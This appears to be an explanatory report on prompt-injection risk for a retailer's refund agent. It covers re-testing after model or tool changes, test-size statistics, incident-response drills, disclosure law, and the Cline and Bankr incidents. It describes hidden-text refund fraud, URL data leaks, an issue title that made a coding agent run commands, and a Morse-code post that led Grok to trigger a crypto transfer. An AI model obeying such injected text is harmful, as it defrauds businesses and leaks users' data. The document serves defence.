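The retailer's customers keep asking where their parcels are, so the application company decides to let the support agent look at couriers' websites. It has tested the agent against hundreds of malicious emails but never against a malicious web page. In the same month, the provider releases a new model and adjusts a filter. Each of these changes makes only some of the earlier test results out of date. If the application company knows which ones, it doesn't have to repeat every test after each change.

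### Four kinds of change

| Change | In the retailer's case | Results that no longer hold | Results that still hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider replaces or updates the model | Version 4.3 replaces version 4.2 | All attack success rates, including the provider's own rate for web pages | Tests of program code, such as the warehouse check |
| The provider alters a safeguard under the same model name | The input filter starts checking web pages and becomes less strict | Success rates with the filter on; the share of honest emails it blocks | Success rates with the filter off |
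| The provider adds a feature, such as memory, browsing or connectors | The application company turns on the provider's new browser | Success rates for the whole agent; tests of what it can send to outsiders | Success rates with the browser off |
| The application company adds a tool or data source | It writes its own tool for reading couriers' pages | The same as for the provider's browser | The provider's rates for the bare model |

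Either of the last two changes could let the retailer's agent browse the web. For example, OpenAI's *Changelog* shows that in September the company added a browser to its Agents API, a service that runs agents for application companies.

NIST asked in January how updating an agent differs from updating ordinary software. One difference is that a change to one part can invalidate tests of another. Adding browsing, for example, weakens the limits on outgoing traffic, because an injected instruction could make the agent open a web address that contains a shopper's name, revealing it to whoever runs the site. The harness should therefore let the agent open only the couriers' sites.

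A change meant to speed up refunds could also undo the warehouse check. Warehouse records are sometimes two days late, so someone might let the refund tool accept a courier's page showing that a parcel has arrived. The old test, a refund request with no return on record, would still pass. But a customer could now keep his blender and get a refund by posting back a box of newspaper, because the courier's page shows only that a parcel was delivered.

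A new feature or interface can affect the risk of attack more than a new model does. VentureBeat reports that all 200 injection attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. With up to 200 attempts, attackers succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a similar gap for GPT-5.6, which did well against injections typed into a chat and worse against those that arrived through tools and outside content.

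### Whether new versions resist attacks better

Newer models usually resist attacks better, but not on every test. GPT-5.2 Instant resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-5.1 Instant. OpenAI attributed some of the errors to the grader, but the rest appeared to reflect a real decline on some requests about illicit activity.

Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Safety instructions in the system prompt of claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product, improved the model's replies. An application company that uses the API writes its own system prompt, so it would have to add such instructions there.

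In published results, newer models mostly resist prompt injection better than older ones. In a Gray Swan test that allowed 15 attempts, the attack success rate fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Claude Opus 5, according to The Decoder. But a gain on one test doesn't guarantee a gain on another. Claude Mythos 5 had the best Gray Swan result at its release, yet it scored between two earlier models on coding and computer-use safety, Anthropic reports.

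The providers published all of these results themselves. A model could easily get worse at handling something as specific as false claims about returned blenders without a noticeable change in the averages.

Safeguards outside the model can reduce successful attacks more than a new model version does. In Anthropic's browser tests, with reasoning on and safeguards off, 50.7% of attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 31.5% against the later Opus 4.8. Turning the safeguards on cut the rate for Opus 4.8 to 0.5%, VentureBeat reports. An application company that relies on that lower rate needs to hear about changes to the safeguards as much as about new models.

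### Pinned versions, aliases and notice

A *pinned version* is a model name that always refers to the same trained model. An *alias* is a name that the provider can redirect to a newer model. The comparison below draws on Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* and *Model deprecations*, and on the published rules of OpenAI, Google (as of July 2026) and Microsoft, which runs the hosting platform Foundry.

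| Service | What stays fixed | What can move | Minimum notice before retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude API | Every full model ID | Short names for models older than the 4.6 generation | 60 days |
| OpenAI API | Dated versions | Aliases such as "chat-latest" | Six months; three for specialised models; about two weeks for previews |
| Gemini API | Stable versions, which "usually don't change" | "Latest" names, after two weeks' notice by email | Two weeks for previews |
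| Microsoft Foundry | Versions in general release | Deployments set to upgrade automatically | 60 days; 30 for previews |

A model's behaviour can change even when an application pins the model's name. Anthropic keeps the *weights*, the numbers a model learned in training, constant for each model ID, but it can still change the safety classifiers, the software that routes requests and the method for choosing each word. In September, OpenAI fixed an error in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna processed images. It kept the models' names and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations.

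The notice periods in the table cover retirements and moving aliases, but not changes to a classifier. The application company's contract should therefore require notice of classifier changes too.

Providers can also change how model names work. In 2025, Anthropic usually moved its undated names to the newest version within a week of release. Since the 4.6 generation, each undated name has been pinned to one version. A developer who learned the old rule might wrongly expect "claude-sonnet-4-6" to update automatically.

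Hosting platforms add their own rules for upgrading and retiring models. Amazon Bedrock sets its own retirement dates for Claude models, so Anthropic's dates may not apply there. Microsoft says Foundry customers can choose to upgrade when a new default version appears, when the old version retires, or never. If they choose never, their product stops working on the retirement date. When two versions of GPT-4o retired in March, Microsoft automatically moved standard deployments to GPT-5.1.

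Foundry also has a *model router*, which picks a model for each request. InfoQ (2026) reported in August that Microsoft had changed which models the router could pick. Customers on the default settings gained two models they had never tested and lost four they might have been using, without deploying anything. Those who had chosen their own models didn't receive the new ones.

Providers can give less notice of a model's shutdown than their policies normally require. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for models in general release unless safety or compliance requires less. Yet for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 it lists a notice date of 14 October 2026 and a shutdown date of 14 January 2027, only three months later, and gives no reason for the shorter period.

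Sixty days' notice can also fall at a busy time. On 23 November, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.5 would retire on 22 January, so a shop that uses it has to test a replacement during the Christmas sales and the returns that follow. After 22 January, the 0.5% figure from Gray Swan's competition will apply to a model that Claude API customers can no longer use.

### When to upgrade

Pinning keeps the application company's test results valid, but it can leave the agent on a less robust model. Anthropic released the more robust Opus 5 in July but won't retire Opus 4.8 before 28 May 2027, so a company could stay on the older model for ten months after the newer one came out.

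Suppose a hundred dishonest customers each make 15 attempts, and Gray Swan's rates apply to the shop's emails. On average, 5.5 customers would fool the old model and 2 would fool the new one. Without a warehouse check, the old model would cost the shop $630 more, at $180 a refund.

An old version also becomes easier to attack as people find and share methods that work on it. Zhou and colleagues describe a tool that can identify which of 42 model versions an application uses, with over 95% accuracy, after only eight exchanges. An attacker could use such a tool to find out which version to practise on.

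Upgrading immediately is also risky. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 resists prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6 but refused more harmless cybersecurity requests in tests of the company's coding tool. GPT-6.2 changes how OpenAI's API handles the field that carries standing instructions, so an application company that upgrades without reading the migration guide could weaken its system prompt.

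A reasonable compromise is to pin the model but start testing each new version in the week it comes out. The company could give itself 30 days to upgrade or record why it hasn't. If the old model has a serious weakness that attackers know about, the company can upgrade after a shorter test and lower the refund limit from $200 to $50 until it finishes the full test.

Changes to the provider's filters are harder to manage because they can also reach customers who have pinned a model version. Customers get new protection at once but have no chance to test it first. Except in emergencies, the provider could switch on a new filter in customers' test accounts a week before it goes live.

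### How many attacks to run

A *regression test* is a fixed set of attacks that a company reruns after each change to see whether a defence has weakened. Even if every attack fails, the size of the set limits what the company can conclude.

The 95% upper bound is the success rate *p* at which *n* independent attempts would all fail only 5% of the time:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

If none of 300 attempts succeeds, the bound on the success rate is 0.99%. A rate above about 1% is therefore unlikely, but 0.5% is still quite possible. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. By the same formula, attacks could still succeed in up to 2.3% of similar scenarios.

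Finding out whether a new version is worse takes more attempts. The usual approximation for the number needed on each version is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

*p*₁ and *p*₂ are the old and new success rates. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5% when nothing has changed. The 0.84 gives the test 80% *power*, an 80% chance of detecting a change from *p*₁ to *p*₂. For a rise from 1% to 3%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.039 / 0.0004, or about 765 attempts per version.

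| Old rate | New rate | Attempts per version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | About 7,830 |
| 1% | 2% | About 2,315 |
| 1% | 3% | About 765 |
| 1% | 5% | About 280 |

The formula relies on a normal approximation, which becomes rough when the test produces only a few successes, as in the last row.

With 300 attempts per version, the company would detect a rise in the attack success rate from 1% to 3% only about 42% of the time. A small test that finds "no significant difference" is therefore weak evidence that nothing has changed. A safer rule is to release the new version only if the upper bound on its attack success rate is below a limit set in advance.

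Testing more emails with fewer repeats would be more informative than repeating the same emails many times, because an email that works once will probably work again. If the company runs 51 emails 15 times each, it gets 765 results. With a correlation of 0.2 between runs of the same email, those results give only about as much information as 200 independent ones (765 / (1 + 14 × 0.2)).

Testing many categories separately makes false alarms more likely. If ten independent categories each have a 5% risk of a false alarm, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will seem to have changed when none has. The company should retest any category that seems to have changed before attributing the change to the new model.

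Testers used to make results more repeatable by lowering a model's *temperature*, the setting that controls how random its replies are. Customers can no longer adjust it on recent Claude models and GPT-6 Astra, so repeating each test matters more.

Program code needs far fewer test runs because it usually gives the same answer each time. One request for a refund on an unreturned blender is enough to check that rule, and the company can repeat the test every night.

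### Why a fixed test set goes stale

Suppose the application company sends its fifty test emails to the provider, which trains its next model on them. The success rate of those emails falls from 6% to zero, but newly written attack emails still work 5% of the time. The test now mainly shows that the model has learned those fifty emails.

Attackers also get better. OpenAI built an automated attacker called GPT-Red and tried it on a copy of the scenarios from Gray Swan's competition. Against GPT-5.1, it found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. A company that relied on the human result would have badly underestimated the risk to the same model from a stronger attacker.

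Some tests become too easy. OpenAI shortened one of its jailbreak tests by removing the examples that all its models, including the old GPT-4o, handled safely. The shorter test distinguishes better between models, but its scores can't be compared with those from the full set.

Old attacks are worth keeping because a later version of the model may be vulnerable to them again. For this reason, OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing. The application company should keep its old attacks, along with some emails that it never shares with the provider or uses for training. For each major release, it should have someone write new attacks and revise any that fail.

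The company should store its tests somewhere it controls, because a provider may close the service that hosts them. OpenAI, for example, scheduled its evaluation service to close on 30 November 2026 and directed customers to another tool.

### From notice to rollback

For the move to web browsing, the companies could follow six steps:

1. **Give notice.** The application company tells the retailer and the provider what will change and when. It also updates its list of deployed models. Microsoft recommends recording each model's version, owner, upgrade policy and fallback.
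2. **Update the threat model.** A *threat model* lists who might attack, by what route and for what gain. It now has to include anyone who can put text on a courier's page, and the leaking of data through web addresses.
3. **Run the regression test.** The company runs the old emails, new malicious web pages and ordinary customer requests on the old and new versions side by side.
4. **Release to a few users.** The agent browses for 5% of emails, and a clerk approves every refund in that group.
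5. **Monitor.** Staff watch for refunds that the warehouse check refuses, attempts to open unlisted sites and a rise in emails passed to clerks. They decide beforehand what numbers would make them stop.
6. **Roll back if necessary.** The company returns to the previous model, settings and tools. It also deletes notes that the agent saved during the trial, because a misleading note would otherwise survive.

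At step 3, the company has to record which model answered each request. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks on one benchmark and handed them to Claude Opus 4.8 partway through. The switch appeared in a separate log but not in the response, so a careless tester could have credited Claude Fable 5 with Claude Opus 4.8's answers.

A limited release doesn't replace the regression test. If the retailer receives 500 malicious emails a month, about 25 will fall in the 5% group. Even if 3% of attacks succeed, there is a 47% chance that none of those 25 will. A limited release is better at revealing everyday problems, such as an agent that can't get past a courier's cookie notice.

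The company can roll back to the old model only until the provider retires it. If the company waits until the last week of the notice period to test the new model, the old one may be retired before testing reveals a problem.

Anthropic released Claude in Chrome, an extension that lets Claude use a web browser, in stages. The company considers the open web an unusually hostile environment for an agent and wanted its most experienced users to try the extension first, so it started with about a thousand subscribers to its Max plan. It used what it learned from them to build safeguards before offering the extension to all paying users, and in March 2026 it still described the product as a research preview.

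This was sensible, but Anthropic doesn't report how many attacks those first users encountered. If one user in a thousand encountered a malicious page each month, there would be a 37% chance that none of the first thousand users encountered one in a given month. With a million users, about a thousand would encounter one each month. Attackers also have little reason to target a product with only a thousand users, so a trial without incidents is weak evidence that the product is secure.

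### Tools that change after approval

The courier might offer a remote tool that reports where a parcel is, so the agent wouldn't have to browse. As with any remote tool, the courier could change it after approval, and according to Anthropic the agent would have no way to tell. Since October, application companies have also been able to replace tools during a conversation, in a running session of OpenAI's Agents API. Changes to remote tools take effect the next time the session calls the model.

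Anthropic maintains a directory of connectors it has reviewed and advises trying other connectors in a sandbox before giving them real data. The harness can guard against later changes by saving the tool's name, description and input fields at approval and refusing to use the tool if any of them changes. This would catch an instruction to attach the customer's order history if it were added to the description, but not a change in the tool's behaviour that left all three unchanged.

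The harness can therefore also limit what it accepts from the tool. Parcel tracking needs only a date and a status from a fixed list, such as "in transit" or "delivered". If the harness discards everything else, an injected paragraph never reaches the model. The tool could still report a false delivery, which is another reason to keep the courier's information out of refund decisions.

Customers can't easily check a remote model either. Zhou and colleagues cite a mid-2024 audit that found 11 of 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models had different patterns of output from Meta's originals. The auditors could compare them because Meta publishes the weights. With a closed model, a customer can only compare today's replies with its own earlier samples. Running the same fifty prompts every day might reveal a change, but the customer would still need the regression test to learn whether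 attacks had become easier.

### Review dates for shared warnings

Shared threat information also goes out of date. The application company's warning about the blender email gives a 30% success rate, which applies only to the model, filters and harness the company tested. Someone should measure the rate again when any of those changes.

Blocks on individual senders should expire automatically, perhaps after 30 days, unless someone renews them. Otherwise an honest customer whose account was briefly stolen may stay blocked for years.

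A company needs to review each detection rule based on its results. If a rule has caught no attacks in six months but has delayed 20 legitimate customer emails a month, it has held up 120 emails for no visible benefit. The company could set the rule to record matches without blocking them, in case the attack comes back. Once a provider has fixed a weakness, the company can move the attack that exploited it from the list of current warnings to the regression test.

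Some records will not be reviewed on time. If nobody has checked the blender warning by its review date of 1 March 2027, the exchange should mark the success rate as out of date. It should keep the advice to check the warehouse before paying a refund, because that advice applies whichever model the agent uses.

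## Responding together to a successful attack

Even well-maintained defences will sometimes let an attack through. If the retailer's agent refunds a customer for a blender they haven't returned, the companies have to prevent further improper refunds before they know what caused the first.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates three activities that people often confuse. *Information sharing* is an ongoing exchange that helps everyone prevent attacks. *Incident reporting* means formally notifying an authority of an event that meets a set threshold, usually because a law requires it. *Incident response* means containing an incident, repairing the damage and recovering, often during the attack. In slides for a NIST workshop in May, the Forum describes response as running in several directions at once,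 among internal teams and affected parties.

Once an attack is causing harm, the companies have much less time to gather facts. The tester who investigated the blender email could run it 200 times before reporting it, but during a live attack the retailer might pay several more refunds while those tests ran. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a duty to report incidents doesn't give anyone the capacity to respond to them. Its members would have to comply with such duties, so they benefit from narrow ones, but the warning is sound because reporting an attack to a regulator doesn't turn off the refund tool.

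### What each company can do

| Step | Only the provider or hosting platform can | Only the application company or retailer can |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Spot the same paragraph in many customers' traffic | Spot a refund with no return |
| Containment | Block a provider account; deploy a classifier for every customer | Turn off the refund tool; revoke the agent's passwords and keys |
| Evidence | Supply filter alerts and a record of which safeguards ran | Supply the email, tool calls, saved notes and payments |
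| Notification | Warn other application companies | Tell shoppers and the retailer's staff |
| Recovery | Retrain the model or adjust its safeguards | Reverse payments; restore the warehouse check |
| Review | Explain why the model and filters let the attack through | Explain why the application acted on it |

If the model runs on a hosting platform, the platform may have to do the searching and blocking.

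Specialists disagree somewhat about how much of this is new. NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026) summarises the talks at the May workshop. Robert Saul, who runs AWS's incident response team for customers, argues that companies can apply their existing planning cycle to new assets. Kyriakos Lambros of the security firm Zenity agrees that the cycle still applies, but says that agents make detection, containment, recovery and evidence collection harder.

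According to the Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), the application company and its customers are mainly responsible for detecting attacks. In the retailer's case, that means comparing refunds with the warehouse records.

To contain an attack, Lambros recommends limiting what the agent is authorised to do instead of cutting off part of a network. CoSAI likewise advises disabling an agent's tools and, if the system keeps notes, resetting its memory. Saul points out that stopping an agent partway through a task can cause new problems. If the retailer's agent stops after paying a refund but before recording it, a clerk may pay the same customer again. The harness should therefore finish or cancel any refund in progress before it shuts the tool off.

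CoSAI advises making forensic copies before containment. But if the agent is paying out another $180 every few minutes, the application company should turn off the refund tool first, since this destroys no evidence. It should then copy everything before clearing the agent's notes, because clearing them does destroy evidence.

The copies should include every tool call and the model's exact reply, as well as the set-up that a tester would record for a flaw report. A model can answer the same prompt differently the next time, so nobody can be sure of recreating a missing reply. James Perry of the security firm CrowdStrike warns that AI systems often don't log what investigators need. The companies therefore have to decide before an attack what to record.

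Somebody also needs the authority to shut off the affected model or tool. In CoSAI's sample table of roles, an incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, an engineer does it, and the legal team is consulted. That process may be sensible for a whole model, but it is too slow for disabling one tool. The engineer on duty should be able to turn off a refund tool without asking anyone, because a mistake would mean that some honest customers have to wait for a clerk to handle their refunds.

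### A timed exercise

CoSAI recommends discussing an invented incident every three months. The retailer's exercise might start with someone turning off the warehouse check on Friday, when the warehouse records are late, and forgetting to turn it back on. Over the weekend, people whose blenders work share the white paragraph in a chat group. From Monday morning, one of them sends it every ten minutes.

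| Time | What happens | What could stall it |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | The agent pays the first wrongful refund | |
| 09:20 | A third refund without a return alerts the application company's engineer | No log links emails to refunds, so nobody notices until the accounts are due |
| 09:45 | She finds white text in all the emails and turns off the refund tool | Only a manager may do this, and he is on a plane |
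| 10:00 | She copies the evidence, then revokes the agent's key to the payment system | Someone has already cleared the agent's notes |
| 10:15 | She calls the retailer, which asks its payment company to stop the refunds | The only number she has is for the sales team |
| 10:30 | She sends the platform and provider the paragraph, the model version and the request numbers | The contact is an account manager who can't start a search |
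| 14:00 | The platform finds the paragraph in six other customers' traffic and warns them; the provider finds an account where someone practised it and blocks the account | Neither company kept any prompts to search |
| 17:00 | The provider turns on a temporary classifier for the paragraph | The classifier also blocks honest emails about returns |
| Tuesday 11:00 | The application company restores the warehouse check and tests it with reworded emails | The test system still has the old settings |
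| Wednesday 09:00 | Refunds resume, and a clerk approves each one for a week | No clerk is free |
| Monday, two weeks after the attack | All four companies review the incident | Each reviews only its own part |

By 09:45 the agent has paid five refunds, or $900. If the payment company can stop three of them, the retailer loses $360. If the engineer had to wait until 17:15 for the manager to land, the agent would have paid fifty refunds, or $9,000.

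Participants should actually carry out as many steps as they can, such as opening the log, dialling the number and turning off the tool in a test system. The Coalition for Secure AI wants companies to test the off switch of highly autonomous agents every month or after each deployment. It also expects platforms to promise how quickly they will act in an incident. Without such a promise, participants can't count on the 14:00 entry happening on time.

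Restoring refunds gradually follows advice from the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, which recommends re-enabling AI features with stronger approvals, filtering and monitoring. The clerk gives the retailer some protection if the repair is incomplete.

CoSAI suggests holding the review within one to two weeks of resolving the incident, and looking for weaknesses in the system rather than someone to blame. In the retailer's case, the reviewers should ask why one person could turn off the warehouse check with no reminder to restore it, and why the provider's model treated the white paragraph as true. Each resulting task needs an owner and a deadline, or the same attack may succeed again.

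A second exercise could use an attack that leaves its main evidence outside the companies' logs. Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, describes a hypothetical fraud in which a product page contains hidden instructions. A shopper's AI agent reads the page while arranging a return, follows the instructions and claims a refund without proof of shipping. The retailer would receive an ordinary-looking request, and the malicious text would be in the records of the company that runs the shopper's agent. The retailer would have to find that company and persuade it to help.

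### Cline and the token that still worked

In December 2025 Cline, which makes a coding assistant, set up a separate agent, running on Anthropic's Claude, to sort problem reports filed on GitHub, a site where developers keep code. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and the agent could run commands on the machine where it worked. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) is the company's account of what followed, and *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) is by the researcher who found the flaw.

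| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline puts the agent into service |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports that a malicious report title can make the agent run commands, which could lead to theft of Cline's publishing credentials |
| 8 January to 7 February | Khan tries three more times to get a response |
| Late January to 3 February | Someone files test reports, and Cline's nightly releases fail in suspicious ways |
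| 9 February | Khan publishes; Cline removes the agent within 30 minutes and starts replacing credentials, but deletes the wrong token for npm, a public software registry |
| 10 February | Khan forwards an anonymous claim that stolen credentials still work |
| 11 February | Cline replies that it has revoked them all |
| 17 February, 03:26 Pacific time | Someone uses the surviving token to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool |
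| 17 February, about 11:30 | Cline has published a clean version, withdrawn its support for the altered one and revoked the right token |

The test reports came from an account called "glthub-actions", with an "l" in place of the first "i", according to *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*. Khan considers the sorting agent the most obvious way in but can't prove that the attacker used it.

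The harm was small. The altered version was available for about eight hours and installed the open-source assistant OpenClaw without users' permission. But the attacker could have used the same token to spread malicious code to every developer who installed the update.

Cline's response failed first at notification, because nobody acted on Khan's report for 39 days, and then at recovery. Cline had checked npm's management page, which showed no active tokens but didn't list the exposed one. Cline now tests whether the old credential itself still works. It later told Khan that he was right and that it should have investigated his second warning more carefully. Rizwan doesn't mention that warning, although it is probably the most useful lesson of the incident.

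Neither account describes any action by Anthropic, so the public record doesn't show whether the two companies coordinated. If its data terms allowed it, Anthropic could have looked for similar attacks on other customers, which would have been worthwhile because researchers had already publicly described the same unsafe set-up. The model was Claude Opus 4.5, which had the lowest attack success rate in Gray Swan's competition. It ran the planted command in all of Khan's tests, though he doesn't say how many he ran.

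### Bankr and the lost block

Bankr lets people move cryptocurrency by posting instructions on X. It created a wallet for Grok, xAI's chatbot, because Grok's account had interacted with the service. Bankr treated Grok's public replies as commands. This created much the same problem as an attack on an application built on another company's model, though the case isn't quite that kind of attack.

The attack happened around 4 May 2026. According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, the attacker first gave Grok's wallet a membership token that enabled transfers. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026) reports that he then posted a message in Morse code. Grok translated it into an instruction to Bankr, which sent him three billion tokens worth roughly $155,000 to $200,000. The original message is gone, so this part of the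 account relies on other posts from the time.

A Bankr developer said 80% of the money had come back and that the company would discuss the rest with the token's community. Bankr couldn't cancel the transfer, so the recovery depended on people outside the company.

The developer also said that an earlier version of Bankr's agent ignored Grok's replies to prevent this kind of attack, but that the block was missing after a rewrite. Bankr may have originally added the block after an incident in March 2025. OECD's *Grok AI Breaks Free, Creates Crypto Tokens, Bankrbot Disables Interactions* (2025), an AI-generated summary, says Grok created 17 tokens through Bankr and that the developers then cut off its access. A regression test containing one message from Grok could have revealed the missing block.

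After the theft, Bankr added a stronger block and reminded wallet owners of existing controls, including one that stops Bankr from acting on replies on X. The published accounts don't show whether Bankr contacted xAI or whether xAI took any action, such as changing how Grok handles encoded text.

### Who must report an incident

An ordinary prompt injection rarely meets the thresholds in laws about AI. Laws on product security and personal data are more likely to apply.

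| Law | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Company that puts a high-risk AI system on the market | Authority in the country where the incident happened | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a model with systemic risk | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code of practice |
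| EU Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Manufacturer of a product with digital elements | National incident response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Warning in 24 hours; fuller notice in 72; final report 14 days after a fix is available |
| California's SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
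| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Organisation that decides how to use the personal data | Data protection authority | 72 hours |

Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the application company usually has to report serious incidents, as the "provider" of the system. A *serious incident* causes death or serious harm to health, property or the environment, seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, or breaches laws that protect fundamental rights. The retailer's fifty wrongful blender refunds don't meet this definition, and its agent probably isn't high-risk anyway. The EU has also postponed its high-risk rules to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system, so Article 73 has little practical effect yet.

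The reporting duties in the Cyber Resilience Act have applied since 11 September 2026. They cover any vulnerability in a product if there is reliable evidence that an attacker has exploited it, however small the loss. An injection could therefore trigger these duties if it exploited a flaw in software that customers install. The retailer's agent is an online service and probably falls outside the Act, unless the application company sells it as part of such a product.

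The Act also covers severe security incidents. The first two deadlines are the same, and the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notice. Cline's February incident would probably count if it happened now and the Act covered Cline's tool, because whoever held the token could have sent malicious code to users. Software not supplied commercially is exempt.

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It does not cover an application company that merely uses such a model. A *critical safety incident* includes:

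- tampering with or stealing a model's weights, or losing control of a model, if this causes death or injury;
- harm from a *catastrophic risk*, which means a contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds;
- a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

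A refund fraud falls short of the $1 billion threshold by about 5.6 million blenders.

The Frontier Model Forum argues that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if companies must state the cause before they have found it. The EU's rules partly avoid this problem. Article 73 of the AI Act allows an incomplete first report, and the Cyber Resilience Act requires details in stages. An application company can therefore report an attack before anyone knows its cause.

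The GDPR matters most if the agent leaks personal data. If an email got the retailer's agent to reveal shoppers' addresses, the application company would have to tell the retailer without undue delay. The retailer would have to notify the data protection authority unless the leak was unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk was high, it would also have to tell the shoppers. If the retailer learned of the leak from the engineer's call at 10:15 on Monday, it would have until 10:15 on Thursday to notify the authority.
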